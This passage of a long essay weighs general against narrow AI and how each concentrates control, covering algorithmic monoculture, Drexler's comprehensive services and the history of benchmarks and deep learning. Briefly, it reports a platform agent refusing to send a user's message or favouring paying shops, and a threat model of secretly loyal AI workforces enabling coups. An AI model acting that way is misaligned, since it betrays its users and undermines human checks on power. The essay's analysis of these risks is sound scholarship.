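The pluralist reading of failures has held up less well. Melanie Mitchell told Goldblum and colleagues in 2023 that no AI system came close to people on the ARC puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on a later test in that series, which suggests that more development could overcome a weakness that had looked fundamental. A pluralist could still call the puzzles one more benchmark that companies optimised for, but if pluralists explain every success that way, no result could count against their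 view.

Broad improvement doesn't prove realism, though. A pupil who spends more years at school usually improves in history, chemistry and French, and extra schooling explains this without assuming one capacity behind all three. Larger models likewise train on more examples of nearly everything. A better test would be whether training on one kind of task improves performance on very different tasks that the training data didn't cover.

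Even if realism is true, it doesn't determine what to build. Oldenburg and colleagues note that a realist can accept that different systems are best under different resource limits. A cheap device for a rural clinic and a data centre might need different designs, even though one theory covered both.

### General methods against specialised ones

Many defenders of convergence argue from history rather than from a theory of intelligence. They cite the pattern that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped until progress levelled off and simpler methods that could use more computation overtook them. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted their own understanding to matter. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers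 of positions beat those that tried to copy how grandmasters think. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Zachary Lipton describes image analysis before deep learning similarly. Practitioners believed that one good hand-designed feature, such as a clever way of describing edges, mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Deep learning made much of that work unnecessary by learning the features from data. The transformer, a network design first built for translation, later topped leaderboards in vision and speech too. Gowers's group in Cambridge had much the same experience with mathematical proofs.

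Most of this history concerns general methods, which are different from general systems. DeepMind's AlphaFold uses a transformer but predicts only protein structures. A programme that applied deep learning to a hundred separate problems would have many goals despite its monoculture of methods, and it would follow Sutton's advice as closely as one that aimed at AGI.

Developers have since turned to general systems as well. In 2023 Lipton told Goldblum and colleagues that researchers used to propose a benchmark and build hundreds of single-purpose models for it, but by then were testing each new general-purpose model on hundreds of benchmarks. The shift is good evidence that one model can do many jobs, but weaker evidence that specialised tools are unnecessary. Wilson gave molecules as an exception. A molecule has no natural orientation, so a researcher may want a network that treats every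 rotation of it alike, and Wilson thought careful mathematics would achieve this better than scale alone.

It is harder to say whether deep learning won on merit, because it also received most of the money. Donoho doubts that it was uniquely suited to success. Companies spent billions of dollars on salaries and computers to develop it, and he expects that the same investment would have improved other methods too. He adds that a different design, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have matched the gain that made deep learning famous in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Lipton suspects that older recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, could have achieved much of what transformers did if they had received similar effort. Nobody has tested either claim at full scale, so both remain informed guesses.

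The record can also be read less favorably. In metric learning, where programs learn to judge how similar two things are, a reassessment found very little progress over more than a decade once it accounted for increased compute. The newer methods had looked better partly because researchers used more compute to tune them than they had used for the older ones.

The importance of compute is consistent with Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which advises using methods that benefit from it. But if the methods that use the most computation win, the organisations that own the most computers have an advantage, which is uncomfortable for anyone worried about control. They have this advantage because converging on those methods was technically sensible.

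### Shared models and their owners

Some defenders therefore argue that economies of scale cause concentration whatever the goal. A large model has a high upfront cost, which an organisation with more customers can spread more thinly. Suppose a general-purpose model costs $1 billion to develop and a narrow system costs $50 million. If the two work equally well and cost the same to run, the general model is cheaper once people need more than 20 different narrow systems. A company with a thousand customers for a flood-forecasting system would also have an advantage over a rival with ten. Alex Smola told Goldblum and colleagues that deep learning was starting to resemble laboratory biology or experimental physics, both of which need a lot of capital.

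The argument is sound but incomplete, because the fixed cost depends on the goal, and a costlier goal supports fewer developers, as Forethought's calculation showed. Economies of scale may therefore explain how a few firms come to dominate, while the choice of goal may partly determine how many there are.

A farmer, a translator and a hospital can all use the same model for purposes its developers never considered. Counting only the developers' goals would miss this variety of uses, which may matter more to the public than variety among laboratories.

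Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, are sceptical of such unification. They examine three reasons that scientists give for valuing it and doubt that any of them clearly applies to transformers:

- Physics can unify its subject because all matter consists of the same particles. A comparable argument for AI would need neural networks to resemble brains. In 1998 a neuroscientist listed six minimum requirements for a biologically inspired network, of which the networks of the time met two, and they have moved little closer since.
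- A unified theory explains things that previously seemed unrelated. One large model might use the same mechanisms for many tasks, but it might also contain many separate mechanisms glued together, in which case understanding one would reveal little about the others.
- Scientists prefer simple theories. One model for everything reduces the number of models, but that model is usually more complicated than the specialised ones it replaces.

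They do accept that shared tools have value. A vision researcher can now borrow a technique from a paper about language, a benefit they call far from trivial. That is probably enough for most engineers, since a tool can be useful without resembling a brain or explaining one.

Fishman and Hancox-Li's practical objections are harder to answer. Scientists trust a finding more when different methods reach it independently, and they can't check for that if only one method works well. When anyone can apply a model anywhere, its users are tempted to skip the linguists or doctors who would notice its mistakes. Fishman and Hancox-Li also argue that whoever controls a general-purpose model has power over more areas of life than the owner of a specialised one.

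The best reply is that unification and ownership are separate issues. Fishman and Hancox-Li themselves suggest that developers could release unified models as open-source software, which anyone could use, improve or check for bias, although a flaw that everyone missed would then affect everyone at once. General-purpose models have also become easier to instruct since 2022. A nurse can now describe a task in ordinary language instead of needing an engineer to build a tool for it, so these models can return some influence to people who know the subject.

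That reply works for decisions about how a model is used, provided the model is open or its owner has to keep the terms fair. But the nurse would still have no say in what the next model will be for.

A field can be very good at reaching targets that few people outside it would have picked, so its success doesn't settle who should choose them. ImageNet contains so many breeds of dog that leading companies, Hardt recalls, competed fiercely to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer. The work still produced methods that were useful far beyond dogs, and ImageNot, which used quite different pictures, ranked the same model designs in the same order. If a rather arbitrary target could drive that much progress, the field might have lost little by letting someone else choose it.

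## The case that varied narrow systems can still concentrate control

Someone can accept every criticism of AGI as a goal and still doubt that giving it up would spread control. A company can own a hundred systems that each do one job as easily as it can own one general model, and some jobs, such as recognising faces in a crowd, give power to whoever has the system. There are at least five ways in which a field with many goals could still leave control in few hands:

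- One organisation owns many narrow systems.
- Many organisations own narrow systems but depend on the same supplier of chips, cloud computing or data.
- Products from many different makers contain the same model.
- A narrow system gives its user direct power over other people.
- Someone joins narrow services together until the combination can do what a general system would.

Each depends on premises that may hold in one industry and fail in another.

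### Owners and suppliers

Owning many systems concentrates control only if owning one helps with the next and customers find it hard to leave. Otherwise the owner has many products, each with its own rivals. A company with an excellent flood-forecasting system has no particular advantage in reading X-rays unless its customers, data, money or computers carry over.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) discuss AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer. They expect agents to start out narrow, with one answering work emails, another ordering groceries and a third watching the financial markets. From the user's point of view, they expect these to merge eventually into a single digital concierge that handles most of what people do online. Each added task improves the others. For example, a concierge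 that has read someone's email can skip the grocery order for a week when they are away. This also makes it hard to leave, because a rival's concierge would have to start without that information.

Kapoor and colleagues think the companies that already dominate search, shopping and communication are the most likely to own the agents. Google, for example, had close to 90% of the search market in 2024. These companies have the users, can record how people work and train agents on those records, and can buy or undercut smaller competitors. This forecast is based on how platforms have behaved, and it could be wrong about who wins. Kapoor and colleagues also call agents an unprecedented opportunity to unseat the incumbents. But they add that challengers such as OpenAI want to become platforms themselves, in which case the owner would change but control would stay just as concentrated.

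Kapoor and colleagues' alternative is an "agent advocate", which would act only for its user and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate and a platform's agent could have the same task, such as buying a week's groceries for under $100, but the platform's agent might favour a shop that pays the platform. Kapoor and colleagues want public access to compute and to models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. None of these measures requires researchers to pursue a wider range of goals.

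A supplier can control its customers only if they can't replace it quickly and it is free to refuse service, raise prices or attach conditions for some customers and not others. A small company that makes software for hospitals might have enough cash for three months but need a year to move to different hardware. It would have to accept almost any terms its hardware supplier set. If it could move in a week, it could reject those terms and switch. Market share alone is therefore a poor measure of a supplier's power.

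Data can create the same dependence within a single narrow field. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that developers of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet, which gives centralised development a potentially decisive advantage. If one company has 20,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, it collects 2 million miles of data daily. A rival with 200 cars needs 100 days to collect as much, so it may decide to license the leader's system instead. Neither company is trying to build a general intelligence. The advantage shrinks if extra miles improve the system less and less, and in some fields a modest amount of data may be enough.

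### One model in many products

Algorithmic monoculture can arise even when the decision-makers who share a model are independent of one another and each product has a different purpose. Suppose five employers each reject 20% of applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032%.

Suppose five employers each reject 20% of applicants, and 100,000 people apply to all five. If the employers decide independently, 32 people would be rejected everywhere. If they all use one model with the same pass mark, anyone who fails at one employer fails at all of them, so 20,000 would be rejected everywhere. The average applicant gets one rejection either way. Real employers would probably fall somewhere in between, because people share prejudices and different algorithms often learn from similar data.

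These figures show that a shared model makes outcomes uniform, but they show control only if somebody can alter the model at will. Suppose the five employers had each downloaded a free model and nobody could change their copies. A fifth of applicants would still fail everywhere, but nobody could choose to make a particular union organiser one of them. A vendor that ran the model on its own computers could do this overnight, even though the five employers had different owners.

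The example also exaggerates how many people a shared model would leave without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a fixed pass mark implies there are more jobs when employers judge independently. If 100,000 people apply for 80,000 jobs and each can take only one, 20,000 will be without a job whether or not employers share a model. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere moves down the list, so one firm's runner-up may get a job at another. A shared model changes which 20,000 people miss out. This argument works for jobs, university places and, roughly, mortgages. It doesn't work where any number of people can be accepted, for example when online shops use one fraud detector to decide whose orders to block.

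A shared model can also make decisions worse on average, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own assessors or use a more accurate ranking from a single vendor. The two firms' assessors make independent errors, but firms that use the vendor get identical lists. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

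An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm, and every ranking of them is either correct or exactly reversed. Each firm's assessors rank the candidates correctly 80% of the time, and the vendor's algorithm does so 88% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own assessors | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
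|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own assessors | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 5.40 each. They would have got 5.48 each if both had kept their own assessors. Both firms miss the best candidate 12% of the time when they share the algorithm, but only 4% of the time with independent assessors, because both assessors have to make a mistake.

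Kleinberg and Raghavan show that there is always an algorithm accurate enough to attract both firms but not accurate enough to make up for the lost independence, provided two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still worth more on average than the second candidate on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

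The first condition means that, at equal accuracy, the firm hiring second would rather have a fresh list than reuse its rival's. If the algorithm becomes just accurate enough to cancel this advantage, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or with its own assessors. Under the second condition, a firm using its own assessors does better if its rival also uses its own, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm has a definite reason to choose it, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

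The loss from monoculture may be small. Hedden and Raghavan cite a more general result that when firms choose freely among shared and independent methods, the best achievable total is at most twice what they actually get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound for a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. In the invented example, the combined value is highest, at 11.22, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other keeps its assessors. When both use the algorithm, the total is 10.80, less than 4% lower.

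These results concern the quality of hiring, not who controls it. A market with only one vendor could match people to jobs almost perfectly, and that vendor could still exclude anyone it chose.

Hedden and Raghavan propose combining many algorithms into one, which could also concentrate control. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own imperfect estimate of everyone's ability. A shared model that averaged all the estimates picked the best people, independent firms came close behind, and an ordinary shared model did noticeably worse. The averaging model does best because every decision uses every firm's information. But its operator would hold all of that information and the final ranking, and a manipulator would have only one system to change, so better decisions could come with more concentrated control. On the other hand, an inspector would have only one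 system to check, and Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to find when every outcome comes from one algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared system may stop learning. Suppose people choose between two restaurants by their average ratings. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, everyone avoids it and nobody finds out that the ratings were misleading. Several groups with separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, such groups identify the better option more often. Real platforms reduce the problem by showing some results they are unsure about. That helps people discover good options, but it also lets the platform decide who gets a chance to prove themselves.

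Competition might break up a monoculture on its own, provided somebody notices the opportunity and acts on it. If every employer uses the same model and overlooks the same good applicants, an employer that looks elsewhere can hire them cheaply. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded them for differing, whereas people learned to differ. In its own study of a freight market, language-model agents converged on the same choices on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the models. Employers that leave decisions to similar models may therefore miss opportunities that human managers would take, unless the market's rules lead them to choose differently.

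### Competition to sell control

A narrow system can also give its user power over people who never chose the system. The user must already have some authority over these people or control something they need, such as wages or a home. The system must let the user do more with that authority or control, and the people affected must be unable to leave or appeal. An employer that tracks how fast each warehouse worker packs boxes meets all three conditions if it is the only large employer in town.

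The number of companies that make such a system may not matter. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) argued that AI's possible harms come from the way people currently develop and use it, "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens", and are not inherent in the technology. He concluded that limiting these harms may take regulation and policies that redirect AI research, and that promoting competition alone may not be enough. He also acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial.

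Competition between makers of warehouse software could fail to protect workers, because the makers compete to please the employer, who pays them. If competition cuts the price of monitoring from $50 to $10 per worker per month, an employer that used to monitor only the loading bay may start monitoring everyone. A competition authority that looked only at the software market would find nothing wrong. Competition between employers would help workers more, since they could then move to a warehouse that didn't monitor them.

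Acemoglu co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, and his *Harms of AI* also calls for a change in the direction of research. But its argument depends on whom research empowers, and a greater variety of goals would not necessarily change that. A field that split its money equally among software for tracking workers, scoring tenants, identifying protesters and predicting which customers will pay more would have four goals, all of which give organizations more power over individuals. Moving a quarter of the money to a tool that helped tenants check their leases would do more for those individuals than adding a fifth way to monitor them.

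Companies can gain similar power over their own customers. Kapoor and colleagues note that the techniques developers use to make models refuse dangerous requests can also enforce a platform's rules. Today platforms usually enforce their rules after a violation, by removing a post or suspending a seller. An agent that writes and sends messages for its user could instead refuse to send one, and the user might have no other convenient way to send it. Even a very narrow agent could have this effect, because the power comes from people relying on it to do something they want to do.

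### Narrow services that add up to a general one

Ten years of research on separate goals could also produce general AI, either by accident or by combining narrow systems. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this model, AI consists of many services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a chip or planning a delivery route. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when no existing one fits. Drexler regards the collection as general intelligence once it can provide any service people ask for, including services nobody has thought of yet.

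Drexler proposed this partly as a safer route to advanced AI. People could test each component separately, and most services would have no reason to pursue goals of their own. A translation system might need to know a lot about chemistry and history to translate well, but its task would end once it produced the translation.

The collection would need a way to send each request to the right service. One method that Drexler discusses represents both requests and services as lists of numbers, arranged so that similar things have similar lists. Suppose the first number measures how much something concerns language and the second how much it concerns medicine, and that each list has length 1 when drawn as an arrow. A request to translate a prescription might be (0.8, 0.6). To compare it with a service, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

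- A general translator at (1, 0) scores 0.8.
- A drug-information service at (0, 1) scores 0.6.
- A medical translator at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

The request goes to the medical translator. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers and learn them from data. If every service scores badly, the coordinator can pass the request to a service that builds new ones. Parts of this already existed in 2019. Drexler describes a translation network in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few specialists chosen from thousands. The specialists had developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them.

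Drexler was less accurate about how companies would build general AI. In his report, he doubted that one system could generalise across the whole range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. Companies have since built single models that translate, write software and prove theorems. Developers could still assemble general AI from narrow systems, however, because they also connect these models to specialised tools, and an agent that can use a good weather model doesn't need to forecast the weather itself.

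Comprehensive services could belong to one organisation or to thousands, and Drexler says the model is compatible with strong or weak centralisation. Many independent groups do AI research, but if AI increasingly automates that research, a group with better private tools can use them to build even better ones. Suppose two groups start with equally good tools, and one improves its tools by 10% a month while the other manages 5%. After two years the leader's tools will be about three times as good. Drexler thinks such a gap could effectively centralise the strongest capabilities.

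Control would probably gather at the coordinator. Thousands of companies might own individual services, but if every request passed through one coordinating service, its owner could rank its own translator first, charge rivals for access or exclude some of them. This matters only if the services work well together, one party runs the coordinator, and no one else has a good substitute. The last condition resembles Drexler's distinction between an enormous capability and a strategic advantage. A company that can design any machine has no advantage over a competitor that can do the same, although both may have great power over people who can't.

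Drexler hopes that independent services will check one another, for instance with one system proposing a design and another looking for flaws. This would catch many mistakes, but it would not restrain an owner who ran both systems and wanted the flawed design. Drexler also accepts that advanced services could empower people with bad intentions, and expects senior human decision-makers to keep strategic choices for themselves. That eases worries about machines taking over more than it eases worries about those decision-makers.

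### The need for other people

Critics of AGI can answer that a general system would remove the need for other people's cooperation, a protection that narrow systems mostly leave in place. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to keep records and engineers to keep the electricity on. Owners have needed employees, who can strike, resign or talk to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need has limited attempts to seize power, and that AI able to replace these people would weaken the limit. They are particularly concerned about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, as well as secret loyalties and exclusive access.

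A police chief can use face recognition to identify who attended a protest. But officers still have to go to the protesters' homes, guards have to run the prison and clerks have to process the paperwork, and any of them might refuse. An AGI connected to enough robots and computers could do all of these jobs, so its owner would have fewer people to persuade. If that is right, AGI concentrates control more than any amount of face recognition can.

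Narrow automation could remove much of the protection that comes from needing many people to cooperate. Suppose an unlawful order needs 1,000 people to carry it out, each has a 1% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that everyone obeys is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If narrow systems reduce the number of people needed to 100, the chance rises to 37%. With ten people it is 90%. Real organisations can survive some refusals, and people's decisions to refuse influence one another, so the real numbers would differ. But the calculation suggests that a ruler doesn't need to replace everyone to become much harder to stop.

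The ruler can dismiss anyone who objects if the last ten staff are interchangeable, but they may have more bargaining power than the original thousand did if only they know how to run the communications network. Narrow systems tend to leave people in the jobs that are hardest to automate, so the remaining staff, though fewer, could be harder to replace and have leverage that a general system would not leave them.

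The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a related case for tool AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Tool AI means systems that people direct and control. These systems may be very capable, but they do not combine high intelligence, broad generality and a high degree of autonomy. Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining all three, and that society can get most of the benefits it wants from AI without doing so. For example, a protein-folding model can predict protein structures far better than any biologist and still be useless for running a ministry. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, along with heavier liability for systems with all three properties.

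Tool AI would preserve the need for human cooperation only as long as the tools stayed separate. Drexler writes that there is no bright line between safe services and dangerous AGI agents, and that anyone with sufficiently comprehensive services could use them to build such an agent. A company could also connect a planning tool, a coding tool and a communications tool, each harmless alone, and let them run together unsupervised. A regulator following Aguirre's approach would therefore need to examine finished products and how customers combine them, as well as individual models.

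Critics of AGI need evidence that general systems would replace the people whose refusal matters most, and that a field with many narrow goals would leave those people in their jobs. Customers would probably pay for the convenience of combined tools, so critics also need a reason to think that companies in such a field would not combine them.

People who argue that narrow systems concentrate control just as well need cases where someone could use a system at will and the people affected could not avoid it. They also need to separate the system's effect from the power its owner already had. A government that jailed critics before it bought face recognition may well jail more afterwards, but only the increase is evidence about the technology.

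## How AI research converged on benchmarks and deep learning

Defenders of shared targets say AI research converged because the approach worked, while critics suspect that the people who funded the research and chose its tests steered it. According to Koch and Peterson's detailed history of the convergence, researchers pursued rival theories of intelligence from 1956 to 1987, benchmarks spread from 1987 to 2011, and deep learning took over between 2012 and 2021, when the history ends.

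They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who brought benchmarks into the field, and studied archives. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords from five families of methods, and estimated how quickly each family produced new papers. These counts start six years after the first government contest, so the account of how benchmarks arrived relies on the interviews and archives. Many leading figures of the first period had died, so the interviewers spoke to people who had trained in their groups instead.

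### Judgement by peers and judgement by score

In most sciences, a field decides what a paper is worth over several years, as reviewers accept it and other researchers take up its method or ignore it. Nobody combines the different values they weigh into one number. Koch and Peterson call this organic evaluation. In formal evaluation, someone chooses one or a few values and a way to measure them in advance, and everyone sees the result at once. A biologist's theory about a bacterium may take years to settle, but a drug that depends on it has to pass a trial with a stated outcome.

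Suppose one speech program transcribes 90% of words correctly after learning from ten hours of recordings, and its makers can explain its mistakes. Another gets 92% after learning from a thousand hours, and nobody understands how. Researchers could disagree for years about which is better. A contest scored on accuracy would pick the second in an afternoon, but only because somebody had already decided to ignore how much data each program needs and how well people understand it.

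Most sciences use both kinds of evaluation, depending on whether a project aims at understanding or at a particular application. Koch and Peterson argue that AI was unusual because formal evaluation took over without an established basic science behind it.

### Rival theories and one main funder

AI researchers usually trace their field to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The field's leading figures soon pursued different approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs to solve problems with the shortcuts that people use. John McCarthy favoured formal logic, and Marvin Minsky thought intelligence would emerge from many limited modules working together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built artificial neural networks, in which simple units loosely modelled on brain cells learn from examples. Deep learning later developed from these networks.

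Experiments could not settle these differences, because computers of the time could handle only toy problems, such as moving simulated blocks. If a program has ten options at each step, it faces 1,000 possible sequences after three steps and 10 billion after ten. Success on a small puzzle was therefore poor evidence that a program could solve a large one.

The main funder was the Pentagon's research agency, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for the next three decades it gave leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon grants of two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems at Stanford, recalled that outsiders saw an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were in. In the early 1970s, 20 or 30 of these researchers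 would meet for a few days to help the agency plan its next year or two of projects. When their explanations of their work's military value sounded silly, agency staff wrote the explanations for them.

Supervision was loose even as funding grew. A history commissioned by DARPA describes programme managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded. They relied instead on how nervous a speaker looked and how other grantees reacted, while the grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another.

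This period counts against the idea that variety spreads control. The researchers disagreed about what intelligence was, and others in the field worked on translation, speech and draughts. One could count these as several goals or as several routes to one goal, since they were all called artificial intelligence. Either way, a single agency supplied much of the money, and a small group at a few universities had a large say in where it went.

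People inside that circle had a lot of freedom. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The older researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA that didn't require results, and conferences where everybody knew each other. A demonstration succeeded if it did something no machine had done before.

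People outside the circle could fare badly. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that attacked Rosenblatt's work and proved that the simplest neural networks could not solve a certain class of problems. Research on such networks made little progress until the 1980s, when other researchers showed that adding layers between input and output overcame the limitation.

The period ended with the collapse of expert systems. These could handle narrow tasks, such as working out which loans a bank's customer qualified for, but specialists had to enter every relevant fact by hand. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the connection between the disease and a patient's sex. Companies had promised far more than the technology could deliver, and investors and government funders withdrew when it fell short.

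### DARPA's contests

Researchers invented shared tests well before DARPA required them. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a dataset that W. H. Highleyman and a colleague made at Bell Labs around 1960. Fifty people each wrote 26 letters and ten digits, which gave 1,800 characters, and Highleyman offered to post copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. One published method had recognised 78.4% of handwritten characters in its inventors' own test but recognised only 19.6% on the shared set. Highleyman called the set an incomplete and temporary standard, and nobody's grant depended on it.

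In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team would build a program to transcribe recordings it had not processed before, and the program that got the most words right would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. Orr and Kang see the competition as an answer to distrust, because funders no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress. They give most of the credit to another manager, Charles Wayne, who ran the first contest in 1987.

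The two entrants were a Carnegie Mellon team, whose system used hand-written rules about language, and the research company BBN, which used a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. It learns these probabilities from recordings, then finds the words most likely to have produced a new recording. Suppose a recording fits the word "sheep" slightly better than "ship", with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. If the speaker has just said "the captain boarded the", the next word might be "ship" with probability 0.9 and "sheep" with probability 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.018 for "ship" and 0.003 for "sheep", so the system writes "ship" without needing a linguist to write a rule for this case.

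BBN's system won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively. The measure was crude, since missing the word "not" counted no more than missing "the", but it settled a dispute that decades of argument had not resolved.

Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering", largely because computers were too weak and digital recordings too scarce to train them properly. Rule-based systems might well have won the same contest in 1970. A benchmark identifies the method that works best with the computers and data available at the time. This helps a funder who wants results soon but can mislead one choosing a direction for the next thirty years.

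*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) provides a separate check on the funder's influence by following authors from topic to topic across about 13,000 computational linguistics papers from 1980 to 2008. From 1989 to 1994, the US government sponsored contests in extracting facts from messages and in answering spoken questions about flights. Only people who entered the message contest could attend its conferences.

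The study measured whether people stayed in the field by calculating, for each pair of successive three-year periods, what share of all the authors in either period had published in both. If 100 people published in each period and 50 of them published in both, the share is 50 out of 150, or a third. The share jumped when the contests began and fell when they ended, though not to its old level. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 were speech researchers, and 16 of those 25 never published at these conferences again after the contests ended. The other nine stayed, mostly by switching from speech to text.

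Researchers largely dropped the contest topics when the contests stopped, but they kept using probabilistic methods. DARPA seems to have influenced the field's goals for about as long as it funded them, and the field's methods for much longer. The evidence for this is based on timing, so statistical methods might have spread anyway as data became cheaper.

### One measure, several methods

Benchmarks did not produce a monoculture of methods straight away. Several families of models competed through the 1990s and 2000s:

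- Decision trees sort cases through a series of simple questions, so people can follow their reasoning.
- Bayesian networks represent how probable one fact is given others. More flexible Bayesian models became popular in the 2000s.
- Support vector machines look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. They took the field by storm in the mid-1990s because they combined good results with mathematical guarantees.
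- Neural networks had a steady following but were hard to train.

With the data and computers then available, these methods were similarly accurate, so other qualities could decide which one researchers preferred. Koch and Peterson point out that papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Theorists studied how much data and computation a method needed, or how simple it was. Separate communities worked on speech, translation, document search and vision. AI arguably had more clearly distinct goals under DARPA's tests than in the years of rival theories, even though a single agency had chosen many of those goals.

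Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks were good for the field. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that comparing results brought researchers together and helped them abandon elegant methods that worked badly. Others missed having funding for ideas that might fail. One blamed Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, for demanding metrics every year. Critics in this group thought that, until 2011, the habit of funding only what scored well immediately had held back neural networks, which benchmarks later made dominant.

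Companies gradually joined DARPA in setting the tests. Orr and Kang report that the Netflix Prize drew more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries, but Netflix alone chose the goal and the measure. It never used the winning entry, a combination of 104 algorithms that was too complicated to be worth installing. Over the three years the field spent on predicting film ratings, those predictions also became less important to Netflix, because it was moving from posting DVDs to streaming and could see what customers did instead.

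A small number of organisations create the most widely used tests. A researcher interviewed by AIhub said that datasets from about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. More recently, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks companies highlight serve the companies' market position more than scientific measurement.

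### AlexNet and the contest of 2012

Researchers usually credit the rise of deep learning to the 2012 round of the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. No entry used deep learning in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

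AlexNet's design was close to that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size, as LeCun's network had about 10,000 adjustable values and AlexNet had 60 million. AlexNet's makers used graphics chips to train it on more than a million labelled pictures, and wrote that faster chips and larger datasets would improve it further.

The number of deep learning papers surged from 2013, while the number on the other families stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson treat this as an effective decline in the other families, since the field as a whole was growing fast. Growth in one method can make a field far more concentrated even if no other method loses papers. Suppose five methods each produce 100 papers a year, so that each has a fifth of the total and the Herfindahl index is 0.2. If one method then grows to 1,600 papers while the others remain at 100, its share rises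 to 80% and the others fall to 5% each. The index rises to 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65.

The counts therefore don't show that researchers abandoned the older methods, since newcomers may have chosen deep learning. The counts also exclude statistics journals and other venues outside the 14, where some of the older methods may have continued to develop. They are good evidence that attention narrowed, but weaker evidence that deep learning ended lines of research that would otherwise have flourished.

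Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that a team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber won four computer vision contests with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, but that these wins did much less to convert the field than deep learning's win on ImageNet. They suggest that ImageNet's size made the difference. Its better-established predecessor had 20 classes and fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and nearly 1.5 million pictures. Researchers took success on such a large dataset as a sign that the method would work on almost anything.

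Dotan and Milli argue that the result did not straightforwardly prove deep learning better, because methods improve with data at different rates. Suppose method A gets 70% of cases right with 1,000 examples and 80% with a million, while method B gets 50% right with 1,000 and 95% with a million. B would win a contest with a million examples, but a small clinic with 1,000 scans should pick A. When the field started testing mainly with huge datasets and powerful computers, it adopted the conditions that suited deep learning best. Deep learning was still weaker at causal and logical reasoning, which might have counted for more if a different contest had become famous.

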